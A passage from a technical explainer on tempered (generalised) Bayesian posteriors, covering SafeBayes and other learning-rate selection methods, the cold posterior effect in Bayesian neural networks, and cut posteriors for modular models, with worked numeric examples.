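In 2016, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued that a learning rate is not an arbitrary addition to Bayes' rule. Wu and Martin summarise their argument. If the model is wrong, the learner is looking for the parameter with the lowest expected loss. Doubling every loss doesn't change which parameter that is, so the goal of learning doesn't determine how heavily the losses should count against the prior. Log loss, unlike other losses, has a natural scale because the probabilities in each hypothesis have to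 sum to one, but that scale is the right one only when some hypothesis is true.

### Concentration needs a ceiling, coverage an exact value

Analysts temper a posterior either to make it concentrate on the best hypothesis when it otherwise wouldn't, as in the classification and regression examples, or to give its intervals the right width. A value of η that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the other.

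Tempering helps a posterior settle. If a coin is fair and a false hypothesis gives it a 75% chance of heads, each head multiplies the likelihood ratio of the false hypothesis to the true one by 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. These factors average exactly 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1 however many tosses there are. In most runs the ratio becomes tiny, but rare runs with unusually many heads keep the average up. With η = ½, the factors become their square roots, 1.22 and 0.71, which average 0.966, so the expected ratio falls to 0.03 after 100 tosses. Rare runs that favor a bad hypothesis then matter less and less, even if the class contains infinitely many bad hypotheses, provided that none is too close to the truth.

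For this reason, when the model is correct, a tempered posterior converges to the truth under weaker conditions than an ordinary one. Wu and Martin cite a result by Walker and Hjort that any η below 1 is enough if the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the truth. The ordinary posterior also needs a condition on the hypothesis class as a whole.

With a misspecified model, the learner has to find the best hypothesis instead of the true one, and an η just below 1 may not be enough. Take the variance-4 example again, and consider a hypothesis whose mean is wrong by d. If an observation differs from the true mean by e, the tempered likelihood ratio of this hypothesis to the best one is exp(η(de − d²/2)). Since e is normal with variance 4, the ratio has an average of

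exp(2η²d² − ηd²/2)

This is at most 1 only if η ≤ ¼. Under that condition, bad hypotheses can't gain on the best one in expectation, just as if the model were right. In a one-parameter model the posterior settles even at η = 1, so the condition matters mainly for large classes.

The infinite list of classifiers is such a class. After 1,000 examples, the best classifier has a loss of 722 bits, which counts as 361 bits when η is ½. The lucky classifier with a perfect record still has a prior penalty of about 620 bits, because η doesn't affect the prior. Less lucky classifiers come earlier in the list and have smaller penalties, but they have made errors, and the lowest total among them is about 410 bits. The learner prefers the best classifier by roughly 50 bits, and this lead grows with more data. Any learning rate below about 0.8 would work in this example.

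A learner who only needs to find the best hypothesis can choose any η under the ceiling, though lowering η slows learning. Correct intervals require one particular value. In the variance-4 example, η = 0.01 is safely below the ceiling, but it makes the intervals five times too wide. Only η = ¼ gives 95% coverage. For a normal mean, the right value is the assumed variance divided by the true variance, which the analyst doesn't know.

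### SafeBayes

Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm looks for a learning rate low enough for the posterior to settle. It works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values in their main experiment, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
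3. Record the log loss that a single hypothesis, drawn at random from this posterior, would have on the new observation. The algorithm uses the average over all possible draws, so it doesn't need random numbers.
4. Add up these losses over the whole dataset.
5. Keep the η with the lowest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie, and use it to compute a tempered posterior from all the data.

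With 100 observations, this requires computing 2,500 posteriors. That is easy for linear models, where formulas like the ones above exist, but takes a lot of computation for models that need simulation.

Choosing η by the loss of the learner's actual prediction, which averages over the posterior, tends to give an η close to 1, where the problem occurs. Most Bayesians would try this method first, and Grünwald and van Ommen tried it too. In the earlier table of invented losses, a learner judged by the mixture's log loss would keep the wiggly curves, although the flat line would do better by more than 3 nats per observation if the learner were judged by single draws.

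A random draw from the posterior can't hide bad hypotheses in this way, because its expected loss can't be lower than that of the best hypothesis in the class. It can come close only if the posterior gives most of its weight to hypotheses that are nearly as good as the best. In the regression model, those hypotheses also have low squared error.

The mixability gap is the extra loss from predicting with single draws instead of the mixture. In the regression with 50 inputs, a version of this gap rose sharply at about η = 0.5, and SafeBayes chose values of η near 0.4 in most runs.

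Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis if the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near it and there is a limit on how much the likelihoods of any two hypotheses can differ. The proof applies to the average of the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final one. The regression model has no such limit on likelihoods. A curve through (0, 0) can give the points there arbitrarily high density if its noise variance is small enough, so no positive η satisfies the condition on average ratios for every curve. The evidence that SafeBayes works on those data therefore comes from experiments.

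### How it did on the regression data

In the polynomial example, where about half of the 100 points lie exactly at (0, 0), SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4, and its average curve stayed close to the true flat line. It did about as well as ordinary Bayes trained only on the noisy points.

In the main experiment with 50 inputs, Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as when the model was correct. That is about the best one could hope for, since half of the observations carry almost no information. Its results hardly changed with 100 inputs instead of 50, and it also kept working when 75% of the points were at zero. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes, but still competitive.

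They compared SafeBayes with other ways to choose the number of inputs. AIC and BIC add a penalty for each parameter to the model's loss on the data, and cross-validation tests each candidate model on data left out of the fit. AIC and generalised cross-validation made errors much like those of ordinary Bayes and recovered less well as data accumulated. BIC and ten-fold cross-validation eventually found the right four inputs, while leave-one-out cross-validation often kept choosing too many. With fewer than 150 observations, none of these methods matched SafeBayes. Their errors rose before falling, while SafeBayes's errors fell almost from the start.

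Cross-validation worked when Grünwald and van Ommen used it to choose η and measured squared error. With log loss it failed badly, for the same reason that the mixture's loss is misleading. The choice of loss therefore mattered more here than the choice between SafeBayes and cross-validation. An analyst who cares only about squared error could reasonably use cross-validation, which is more familiar, though its estimates of prediction accuracy were slightly worse.

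SafeBayes's early predictions rest on very few observations and can dominate the total loss. Counting only the second half of the predictions helped in two experiments and made little difference in most others. A more serious problem arose in ridge regression when the analyst fixed the noise variance in advance. If that variance is much too large, the prediction errors barely affect the total loss, which then mostly penalizes the spread of the posterior. A high η reduces the spread, so SafeBayes selects one. With small samples, it did worse than ordinary Bayes. A variant that predicts with the posterior's average parameters, instead of a random draw, has no such penalty and did very well.

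### Choosing the rate to fix the intervals

Other methods aim at the width of the posterior, directly or indirectly. Wu and Martin describe three and compare them with SafeBayes.

Holmes and Walker match information. They measure how much one observation changes the learner's beliefs, using the squared difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior, averaged over the prior. Tempering multiplies this quantity by η². They choose η so that the tempered rule gains as much from real data, on average, as the ordinary rule would gain if the best hypothesis were true. This gives

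η = √(expected gain under the best hypothesis / expected gain under the true distribution)

In the variance-4 example, if the prior is centred on the true mean and has variance s², the formula gives η = √[(1 + s²)/(4 + s²)]. With s² = 1, η is 0.63, and nominal 95% intervals have about 78% coverage in large samples. A vaguer prior moves η closer to 1. Even a prior with almost no spread lowers η only to about 0.5, twice the correct value.

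Lyddon, Holmes and Walker start from a *loss-likelihood bootstrap*. The analyst refits the model many times, each time giving the observations different random weights, and looks at how much the estimates vary. In large samples their spread matches the sandwich covariance. The method then chooses η so that the tempered posterior agrees with this spread overall. In the notation of the earlier section,

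η = trace(V J⁻¹ V) / trace(V)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter this is V/J, which is the correct ¼ in the variance-4 example.

With several parameters, the rate the formula gives can depend on the units. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x² for x between 0 and 1, the correct rate is 7/11 for the slope and 1 for the height at the middle. The formula gives 0.97, which barely changes the slope's intervals. If the analyst fits the same model to the same data but records x as a percentage, from 0 to 100, the slope dominates the trace and the formula gives 0.64.

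Syring and Martin tune η directly for coverage. The analyst draws many new datasets from the observed one, sampling with replacement, and computes a tempered 95% interval from each. The analyst then estimates coverage as the share of these intervals that contain the original estimate, lowers η if that share is below 95% or raises it if the share is above, and repeats the process. This takes many posterior computations, and Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that it gives valid intervals.

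Wu and Martin tested all four methods on a linear regression with four inputs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for most observations, but 0.01 when the first input was in its lowest 5% and 1 when it was in its highest 5%. The model assumed equal noise throughout. These are the averages over 1,000 datasets, where coverage refers to a joint 95% region for all four coefficients:

| Method | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
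|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The bootstrap-matching method made the posterior narrower when it should have made it wider. Its average rate fell towards 1 with more data, so part of the problem is probably that J is hard to estimate when only five observations in a hundred have most of the noise. SafeBayes also fell short on coverage, but it is designed for concentration instead. The mean squared error was the same for all four methods, so η affected only the stated uncertainty in this experiment.

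The differences were much smaller when the noise was the same everywhere but had heavy tails. In the most extreme of these cases, with 100 observations, three of the methods had 96% or 97% coverage and the bootstrap-matching method had 81%.

*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites Wu and Martin's comparison as evidence that no single method resolves severe misspecification, and proposes another, based on a generalisation of Holmes and Walker's measure. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) instead chooses the rate by matching the posterior's variance to an estimate of how much the result would vary between datasets.

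Posterior predictive checks can fail to identify the learning rate η. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) concerns a case in Gaussian models where this failure is exact. The earlier check of the sample average doesn't help either, because its p-value is 0.5 for every η.

### When the weight shrinks as data accumulate

Given enough data, a learner with a fixed η can still become arbitrarily certain, which may be too certain for a model that is only approximately right. Suppose a coin is fair but recording errors make heads appear in 51% of the tosses, and the learner compares 0.50 with 0.51. After 100,000 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.51 are about 5×10⁸ to 1 with ordinary updating, and still about 22,000 to 1 with η = ½.

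Miller and Dunson's *coarsened posterior* addresses this problem. As Jewson describes it, the learner conditions on ideal, uncorrupted data having been close to the observed data, instead of identical to them. If the analyst measures closeness by KL divergence and gives the allowed distance an exponential prior, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

η = α/(α + n)

where a larger α means that the analyst tolerates less error. The effective number of observations, ηn, can never exceed α. With α = 50, the 100,000 tosses count as about 50, and the odds for 0.51 are only 1.01 to 1. The learner keeps the fair coin as a live possibility, as it should if recording errors of that size are plausible. But it would do exactly the same if the coin really were biased. The data can't settle which of these is happening, so α has to come from what the analyst knows about the recording process.

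The coarsened posterior's η shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, worked out the general case in which η falls as the sample grows, including when the analyst chooses η from the data. They found two thresholds, and the normal model shows where these come from. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, the true mean is 1 and n = 10,000, the standard error of the sample average is 0.01.

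| η | Effective observations | Posterior standard deviation | Average pull of the prior on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.302 | 0.091 |

The prior's pull on the posterior mean is about 1/(ηn). For the posterior mean to be as good an estimate as the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples, this pull must be much smaller than the standard error, which is of order 1/√n. So η must be much larger than 1/√n, which is 0.01 in this example. Ray and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for a broad range of models with a fixed number of parameters, whether or not the model is correct.

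The posterior as a whole still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate at smaller values of η, as long as η is much larger than 1/n. When η is at or below 1/n, the effective number of observations stops growing, and the prior continues to affect the shape of the posterior however much data there is. The coarsened posterior is designed to have η in this range.

Common methods for choosing η can unintentionally make it shrink roughly as 1/n. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression in which the model left out an important input. The omission raised the noise variance from 1 to 2, but the model fixed it at 1. When they chose η by cross-validation, using the log loss of the averaged prediction, it fell roughly as 1/n. The likely reason is again that a mixture of hypotheses can make up for a fault they all share. Spreading the posterior over many slopes adds the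 missing variance to the predictions, and the spread is large enough only if η is of order 1/n. When the model was correct, the same method chose an effectively infinite η about half the time, which reduces the posterior to a single point at the maximum likelihood estimate.

SafeBayes and leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error did better in these simulations, giving values of η that approached a constant as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000. On US wage data from 1988, SafeBayes mostly gave values close to 1, even when Ray and colleagues left out a term that clearly belonged in the model, whereas log-loss cross-validation always gave an effectively infinite value. The guarantees hold when η behaves in a certain way as n grows, but they don't identify the best η for a given dataset.

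### What tempering leaves unrepaired

Tempering with a fixed η multiplies every hypothesis's loss by the same number, so the order of the hypotheses and the pseudo-true parameter don't change. In the two-bit example with only A and B, the learner still settles on B and misses the copying rule, though a little later. With η = ½, the odds against A after 100 pairs are about 190,000 to 1 instead of 3×10¹⁰ to 1. SafeBayes doesn't help either, because B has a lower expected loss than A and the algorithm favours a rate at which the posterior settles on B.

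Wu and Martin found the same limit in a medical example. They wanted to estimate the smallest improvement on a diagnostic measure at which patients are more likely than not to say that a treatment worked. They fitted a logistic curve to simulated answers that followed a different curve, and none of the four methods corrected the error. In the worst case, coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell from 73% to 75% with 100 patients to 23% to 29% with 400, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong threshold.

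Changing the loss did help. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic log loss with the number of patients whose answers a threshold predicts wrongly, which the true threshold minimises in expectation. With Syring and Martin's method for choosing η, coverage was between 93% and 97% in every setting they tried, but the intervals were up to three times as wide. With the same loss, SafeBayes gave rates close to 1 and coverage between 59% and 83%.

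A single learning rate also can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter, as the straight-line example showed. In the earlier example with a shared noise level, the correct η is 5,000 for group A's mean and 0.5 for group B's. Tempering the posterior to fix B's intervals would widen A's, which are already much too wide. Calibrating a separate η for each parameter would fix each interval, but then no single posterior would describe both means.

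Finally, tempering slows learning about the parts of the model that were right. When the two-bit learner had all four combinations of the parts of A and B, ten matching pairs gave odds of 357 to 1 for the copying rule. If the learner sets η to ¼ because of its doubts about the first bit, the same ten pairs give odds of about 4 to 1, and it needs 40 pairs to reach 357 to 1. The extra caution has no benefit here because the evidence for copying was sound.

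## Tempering in Bayesian neural networks

Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a learning rate above 1, which gives the data more weight, although the usual advice for a wrong model is to give the data less. Researchers call this improvement the *cold posterior effect*, and they disagree about which part of the model causes it.

A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable weights. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights with a low loss on the training data. A *Bayesian neural network* instead starts with a prior over the weights and predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it, often by sampling.

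### Two ways to sharpen a posterior

Work on neural networks usually describes tempering by the *temperature* T, which is 1/η. A posterior with T below 1 is cold, and one with T above 1 is warm. The term "cold posterior" can mean either of two things:

(prior × likelihood)^(1/T), which sharpens the whole posterior

prior × likelihood^(1/T), which sharpens only the likelihood

Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner observes 2 with noise variance 1. The ordinary posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. At T = ¼, sharpening the whole posterior leaves the mean at 1 and cuts the variance to 0.125. Sharpening only the likelihood is equivalent to observing 2 four times, which moves the mean to 1.6 and cuts the variance to 0.2.

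Most Bayesian neural networks have normal priors centred on zero. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) points out that raising such a prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so the two versions differ only in the width of the prior. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) found that sharpening the likelihood alone produces the same effect.

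### The original experiments

The name comes from a 2020 paper, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Wenzel, Roth and colleagues tested a 20-layer image network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a text network on IMDB film reviews. On the photographs, predictions were much better at temperatures below 0.1 than at T = 1. Even at T = 0.0001, predictions were better than those from both the ordinary posterior and a single conventionally trained network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

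In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the image experiment with the same code. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% and cut the log loss from 0.38 to 0.28.

At T = 0.1 the learner counts every training example ten times. If the prior, the likelihood and the sampling were all correct, this should make predictions worse on average. Wenzel and colleagues first checked the sampling. They generated data from small networks whose weights came from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best, and with their sampler it was. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 still gave better predictions when they changed the number of images per sampling step. They doubted that the likelihood was at fault, because it works well in ordinary training, and mainly suspected the prior.

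### Clean labels in a model that expects errors

A small example shows how a wrong likelihood can make extra weight useful. Suppose images come in many kinds, and each kind contains only cats or only dogs. The model assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, but they are all correct. The learner starts with even odds on cats or dogs for each kind, then sees one image of a certain kind, labeled "cat".

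This label multiplies the odds that the kind is cats by 0.9/0.1 = 9, or by 9^η with tempering. If the resulting probability of cats is p, the learner assigns probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) to the next label being "cat".

| η | T | Probability that the kind is cats | Probability that the next label is "cat" | Log loss on the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.198 |
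| 2 | ½ | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.116 |
| 3 | ⅓ | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.107 |

One clean label is enough to identify the class, but the ordinary learner still assigns a 10% probability to the label being wrong. A higher η reduces that doubt and can also correct wrong predictions. If the prior had favoured dogs by 20 to 1, the ordinary learner would still predict a dog after seeing a cat label, at odds of 20 to 9. With η = 2, it would predict a cat, at odds of 81 to 20.

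Tempering corrects only part of the error. The forecast never rises above 0.9, because the model still gives each new label a 10% chance of being wrong. With the right noise rate, the forecast would reach 1.

The gain also disappears when there is plenty of data. After five labels of the same kind, the ordinary odds are 59,049 to 1, so a higher η changes almost nothing. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a more general proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering doesn't affect predictive performance. But a neural network may have more weights than training examples, and then much of what it has to learn may depend on very few labels.

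### Faults in the likelihood

Aitchison's explanation is that the likelihood leaves out how people chose the images. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers to exclude doubtful cases. Suppose three people label each image independently, and an image enters the dataset only if all three agree. If a network gives probability p that one labeller chooses a particular label, the probability that all three choose it is p³. The single recorded label should therefore count three times. In the cat example, with labellers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the correct odds are 729 to 1, as in the η = 3 row of the table.

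Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, where about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. One dataset contained 12,500 random galaxies, and a curated one contained the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated set and by about 20% on the random set. In a second experiment, Aitchison trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using about 50 people's labels for each image, and cooling made little difference.

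The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. As Aitchison acknowledges, 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as cooling does, so any theory in which the data have too little weight predicts the same outcome. The galaxy result doesn't isolate the effect of curation either, because images people agree on probably also have fewer wrong labels.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model handles label noise. The standard classification likelihood has no parameter for how reliable the labels are. If a learner starts out treating all possible sets of class probabilities as equally likely and then sees one label, it gives that label an average probability of 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes, that is 2%. Sharpening the likelihood with T = 0.01 raises that probability to 50.5%. These figures only illustrate the problem, because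 a real prior over weights doesn't make all class probabilities equally likely. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) had also argued, in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, that common priors overstate the label noise in clean benchmarks.

To test the idea, Kapoor and colleagues changed the model to favour confident predictions on the training images, whatever the class. On CIFAR-10, the standard model did best at T = 0.001, while the changed model did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. This is good evidence that overstated noise contributes to the effect, although the analyst must still choose the new model's own noise setting. Aitchison's results also fit this explanation, since the benefit of cooling disappeared and then reversed as the share of deliberately wrong labels rose.

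*Data augmentation* can weaken the likelihood further. During training, researchers commonly flip or crop each image at random to produce extra versions of it. Kapoor and colleagues show that with K versions, the sampler in effect raises the likelihood of each version to the power 1/K. If the network's predictions for the versions are unrelated, the original image counts as only 1/K of an observation. In the cat example, if flipping an image turned it into a different kind, each kind would get half the weight of the label, and the odds for cats would be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If the network treats all versions alike, the powers add up to 1 and the image keeps its full weight.

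Real images fall between these extremes, and the best temperature depends on the type of augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues found that T = 1 worked best with flips, 0.01 to 0.1 with crops, and 0.0001 or less with a very diverse set of augmentations.

When Izmailov and colleagues turned augmentation off in the CIFAR-10 experiment, cooling became harmful. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2% and raised the log loss from 0.40 to 0.48. They also used a much more accurate sampler, which took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Without augmentation, its predictions at T = 1 beat an average of 50 conventionally trained networks. This is the most direct evidence about the original result, but cooling can still help in practice, since the most accurate of the four runs of the original code used both augmentation and a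 low temperature.

The problem with augmentation goes beyond miscounting. Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues wrote down a valid likelihood for augmented data and still found a cold posterior effect. A valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since people don't label a photograph by looking at every possible crop of it.

### Faults in the prior

Wenzel and colleagues had some reason to suspect the prior. When they drew weights from it, a typical network put most of the CIFAR-10 images into a few classes. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect, so they called for better priors.

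In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Ober and colleagues looked for such priors in the weights of conventionally trained networks. In simple, fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than in a normal distribution. Priors with this feature improved predictions on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and removed or reversed the cold posterior effect.

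In image networks like ResNet-20, nearby weights were correlated. Priors with this correlation also improved predictions, but more at low temperatures than at T = 1, so the cold posterior effect grew. Turning off data augmentation almost eliminated the effect. The prior therefore seems to explain the effect in Fortuin and colleagues' small fully connected networks, but not in their larger image networks.

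The cold posterior effect may have no single cause. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, reproduced it with each of these three factors alone. Kapoor and colleagues reply that all three affect how much label noise the model assumes.

### Underfitting as a common symptom

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describes what these cases have in common. Let G be the training loss of the hypotheses, averaged over the tempered posterior. Then

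dG/dη = −(variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior)

A variance can't be negative, so sharpening the likelihood never raises the average training loss. If sharpening also lowers the loss on new data, the ordinary posterior could have done better on both, which is what Zhang means by underfitting. A wrong model can also overfit, and then a warm posterior predicts better. Zhang gives examples of underfitting and overfitting in linear regression, where the exact posterior is available and there are no sampling errors.

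This explains why misspecification alone doesn't imply a cold posterior effect, but it doesn't show whether the likelihood or the prior is at fault. Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of another model, which generally has a different likelihood and a different prior. In the cat example, setting η to 2 lowers the noise assumed during learning from 10% to 1/82, or about 1.2%. When hypotheses differ in confidence, the new prior also favours those that make confident predictions on the training images. Tempering can therefore count as a correction to either the likelihood or the prior.

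### When the approximation is at fault

A cold posterior can also help when nothing is wrong with the model. Many researchers use a *mean-field* approximation, which treats the weights as independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that cooling this approximation can recover the exact posterior's predictions.

Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. Their sum has a variance of 0.2, and their difference has a variance of 3.8. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.19, so it gives both the sum and the difference a variance of 0.38. A temperature of 0.53 corrects the variance of the sum, but correcting the variance of the difference would take a temperature of 10. If predictions on familiar inputs depend on the sum and predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend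 on the difference, no single temperature is right for both.

The explanations place the fault in different parts:

| Explanation | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Curated labels | Likelihood, which ignores how people selected the images |
| Overstated label noise | Likelihood, or the prior over class probabilities |
| Data augmentation | Likelihood, as the training procedure applies it |
| Poor priors | Prior |
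| Underfitting | Either, since this is a symptom |
| Mean-field approximation | Neither |

### Choosing a temperature and using larger networks

Analysts have mostly chosen T by trying a grid of values. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) instead estimate T from the data as if it were another model parameter, aiming for the lowest log loss on new data. They note that statisticians who temper posteriors usually care more about the posterior itself than about prediction, and so prefer different temperatures.

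The best temperature also depends on the test data. On heavily corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues' accurate sampler did worse at T = 1 than a single conventional network. In a smaller test with noisy handwritten digits, lowering T to 0.001 closed the gap.

Recent work still finds benefits from cooling. In *Priors Matter*, a Bayesian learner playing simplified Atari games scored better at lower temperatures. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that an improved sampler beat its baseline at every temperature tested on CIFAR-10, so better sampling and cooling seem to help separately. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) solves a simple model exactly and finds that the best posterior can be warm, cold or a single point, depending on the problem.

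There is conflicting evidence about whether larger networks need more cooling. Wenzel and colleagues found that deeper and wider fully connected networks needed lower temperatures, while Zhang argues that larger models underfit less and so show a weaker effect. One possible reason is that Wenzel and colleagues used the same standard normal prior at every size, which may have done more harm in larger networks. For mean-field approximations, *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves that in a class of linear networks, predictions at T = 1 return to those of the prior as width grows. The paper therefore studies temperatures that fall as the network gets wider. This failure at T = 1 comes from the approximation, so it doesn't tell us whether the exact posterior of a large network needs cooling. Most of the image results come from ResNet-18 and ResNet-20,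 which are very small by current standards.

### Which way to correct

In the cat example, the right learning rate has a simple formula. If the model assumes an error rate of δ and the true rate is ε, then

η = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] / ln[(1 − δ)/δ]

With an assumed rate of 10%, this gives:

| True share of wrong labels | Right η |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.09 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0 |

As the true rate approaches zero, η grows without limit. A normal model with a known variance behaves similarly. The earlier normal model needed η = ¼ because it assumed too little noise, but a model that assumes a variance of 1 for data with variance 0.25 needs η = 4. SafeBayes, as Grünwald and van Ommen used it, wouldn't help there because their grid stopped at η = 1.

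An analyst therefore needs to know whether the model gives the data too much weight or too little. One model can do both at once. The model with a shared noise level, for example, needed a learning rate far above 1 for one group's mean and below 1 for the other's.

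## Isolating the faulty part

A learning rate changes the weight of all the data. An analyst who knows which part of a model is suspect can instead stop that part from influencing the rest, by estimating the shared parameters from the trusted data alone. Statisticians call this *cutting feedback*. Besides misspecification, *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists other reasons to do it: heavy computation, parameters that the data can't identify, and the convenience of developing parts of a model separately.

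### The cut posterior

A *module* is a part of a larger model with its own data and parameters. Suppose the first module describes data z with a parameter φ, and the second describes data w with φ and a further parameter θ. The analyst trusts the first module and doubts the second. Bayes' rule gives

p(φ, θ | z, w) = p(φ | z, w) × p(θ | φ, w)

The second module affects φ through the first factor, which is

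p(φ | z, w) ∝ p(φ | z) × p(w | φ)

where

p(w | φ) = ∫ p(w | φ, θ) p(θ | φ) dθ

This integral is the *feedback term*. It is the probability that the second module gives to the suspect data for each value of φ, averaged over θ. The *cut posterior* leaves it out:

p_cut(φ, θ) = p(φ | z) × p(θ | φ, w)

The learner's uncertainty about φ still carries over to θ, because θ depends on φ in the second factor. If the likelihood and prior split into separate parts for φ and θ, the feedback term is constant and the cut does not change the posterior.

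### A thousand biased readings

An example from a 2009 paper by Liu, Bayarri and Berger shows how much harm the feedback term can do. An analyst has 100 readings with mean φ and 1,000 readings with mean φ + b, where b is the unknown bias of the second source. All readings have noise variance 1. The analyst gives φ a flat prior but is confident that the bias is small, so gives b a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The true values are φ = 0 and b = 1. Suppose the two sample averages are exactly 0 and 1.

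The unbiased readings alone give φ a normal posterior with mean 0 and variance 1/100. The average of the biased readings differs from φ by the bias, with prior variance 0.01, plus sampling noise with variance 0.001. As a function of φ, the feedback term is therefore a normal curve centred on 1 with variance 0.011. Multiplying the two curves gives the full posterior:

precision = 1/0.01 + 1/0.011 = 190.9

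mean = (0 × 100 + 1 × 90.9) / 190.9 = 0.476

Its standard deviation is 1/√190.9, or 0.072, so the true value of φ is more than six standard deviations away. For a given φ, the posterior for the bias has mean (1 − φ)/1.1 and variance 1/1,100. Averaging over the uncertainty about φ gives these results, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Method | φ (true value 0) | Bias (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
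| Full posterior | 0.476 ± 0.072 | 0.476 ± 0.072 |
| Cut posterior | 0 ± 0.100 | 0.909 ± 0.096 |
| Plugging in φ = 0 | 0 | 0.909 ± 0.030 |

The two sources differ by one unit. The full posterior divides that difference equally between φ and the bias, because the 100 unbiased readings constrain φ exactly as tightly as the prior constrains the bias. More biased readings don't help, since even an unlimited number would give an estimate of 0.5 for φ. With 1,000 biased readings, the analyst would need about 8,200 unbiased ones to bring the error in φ within one posterior standard deviation.

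The last row of the table shows an older two-step method, which treats the first estimate as exact. Its interval for the bias is about three times too narrow. The cut posterior avoids this, but its estimate of the bias is still a little low because the second step uses the same overconfident prior.

The prior for the bias is the only thing wrong with the model. If it had variance 1 instead of 0.01, the full posterior for φ would be 0.010 ± 0.100, almost the same as after a cut. Cutting has the same effect on φ as making this prior infinitely vague.

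Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, simulated this example with a normal prior for φ and measured the total log loss from predicting the readings one at a time. On the unbiased readings, the loss was 144.5 nats for a learner who ignored the biased source and 165.0 for a learner with the full model. The full model did worse than a learner who made every prediction from the prior, whose loss was 151.4. On the biased readings, however, the full model did better than the cut posterior, with a loss of 1,423.2 nats compared with 1,443.4.

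The full posterior gets both φ and b wrong, but it predicts the biased readings better because its estimate of the sum φ + b is more accurate. Jacob and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the distribution for φ by how well it predicts the trusted data, then comparing predictions of the suspect data only among distributions that keep that choice. They reason that the first module should define φ, and that using the same symbol in the second module is an extra assumption.

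### Drug responses, cancer rates and treatment effects

Pharmacologists often link two models. One describes how a drug's concentration in the blood changes over time, and the other describes how the body responds to that concentration. Jacob and colleagues note that scientists generally regard the concentration model as better understood.

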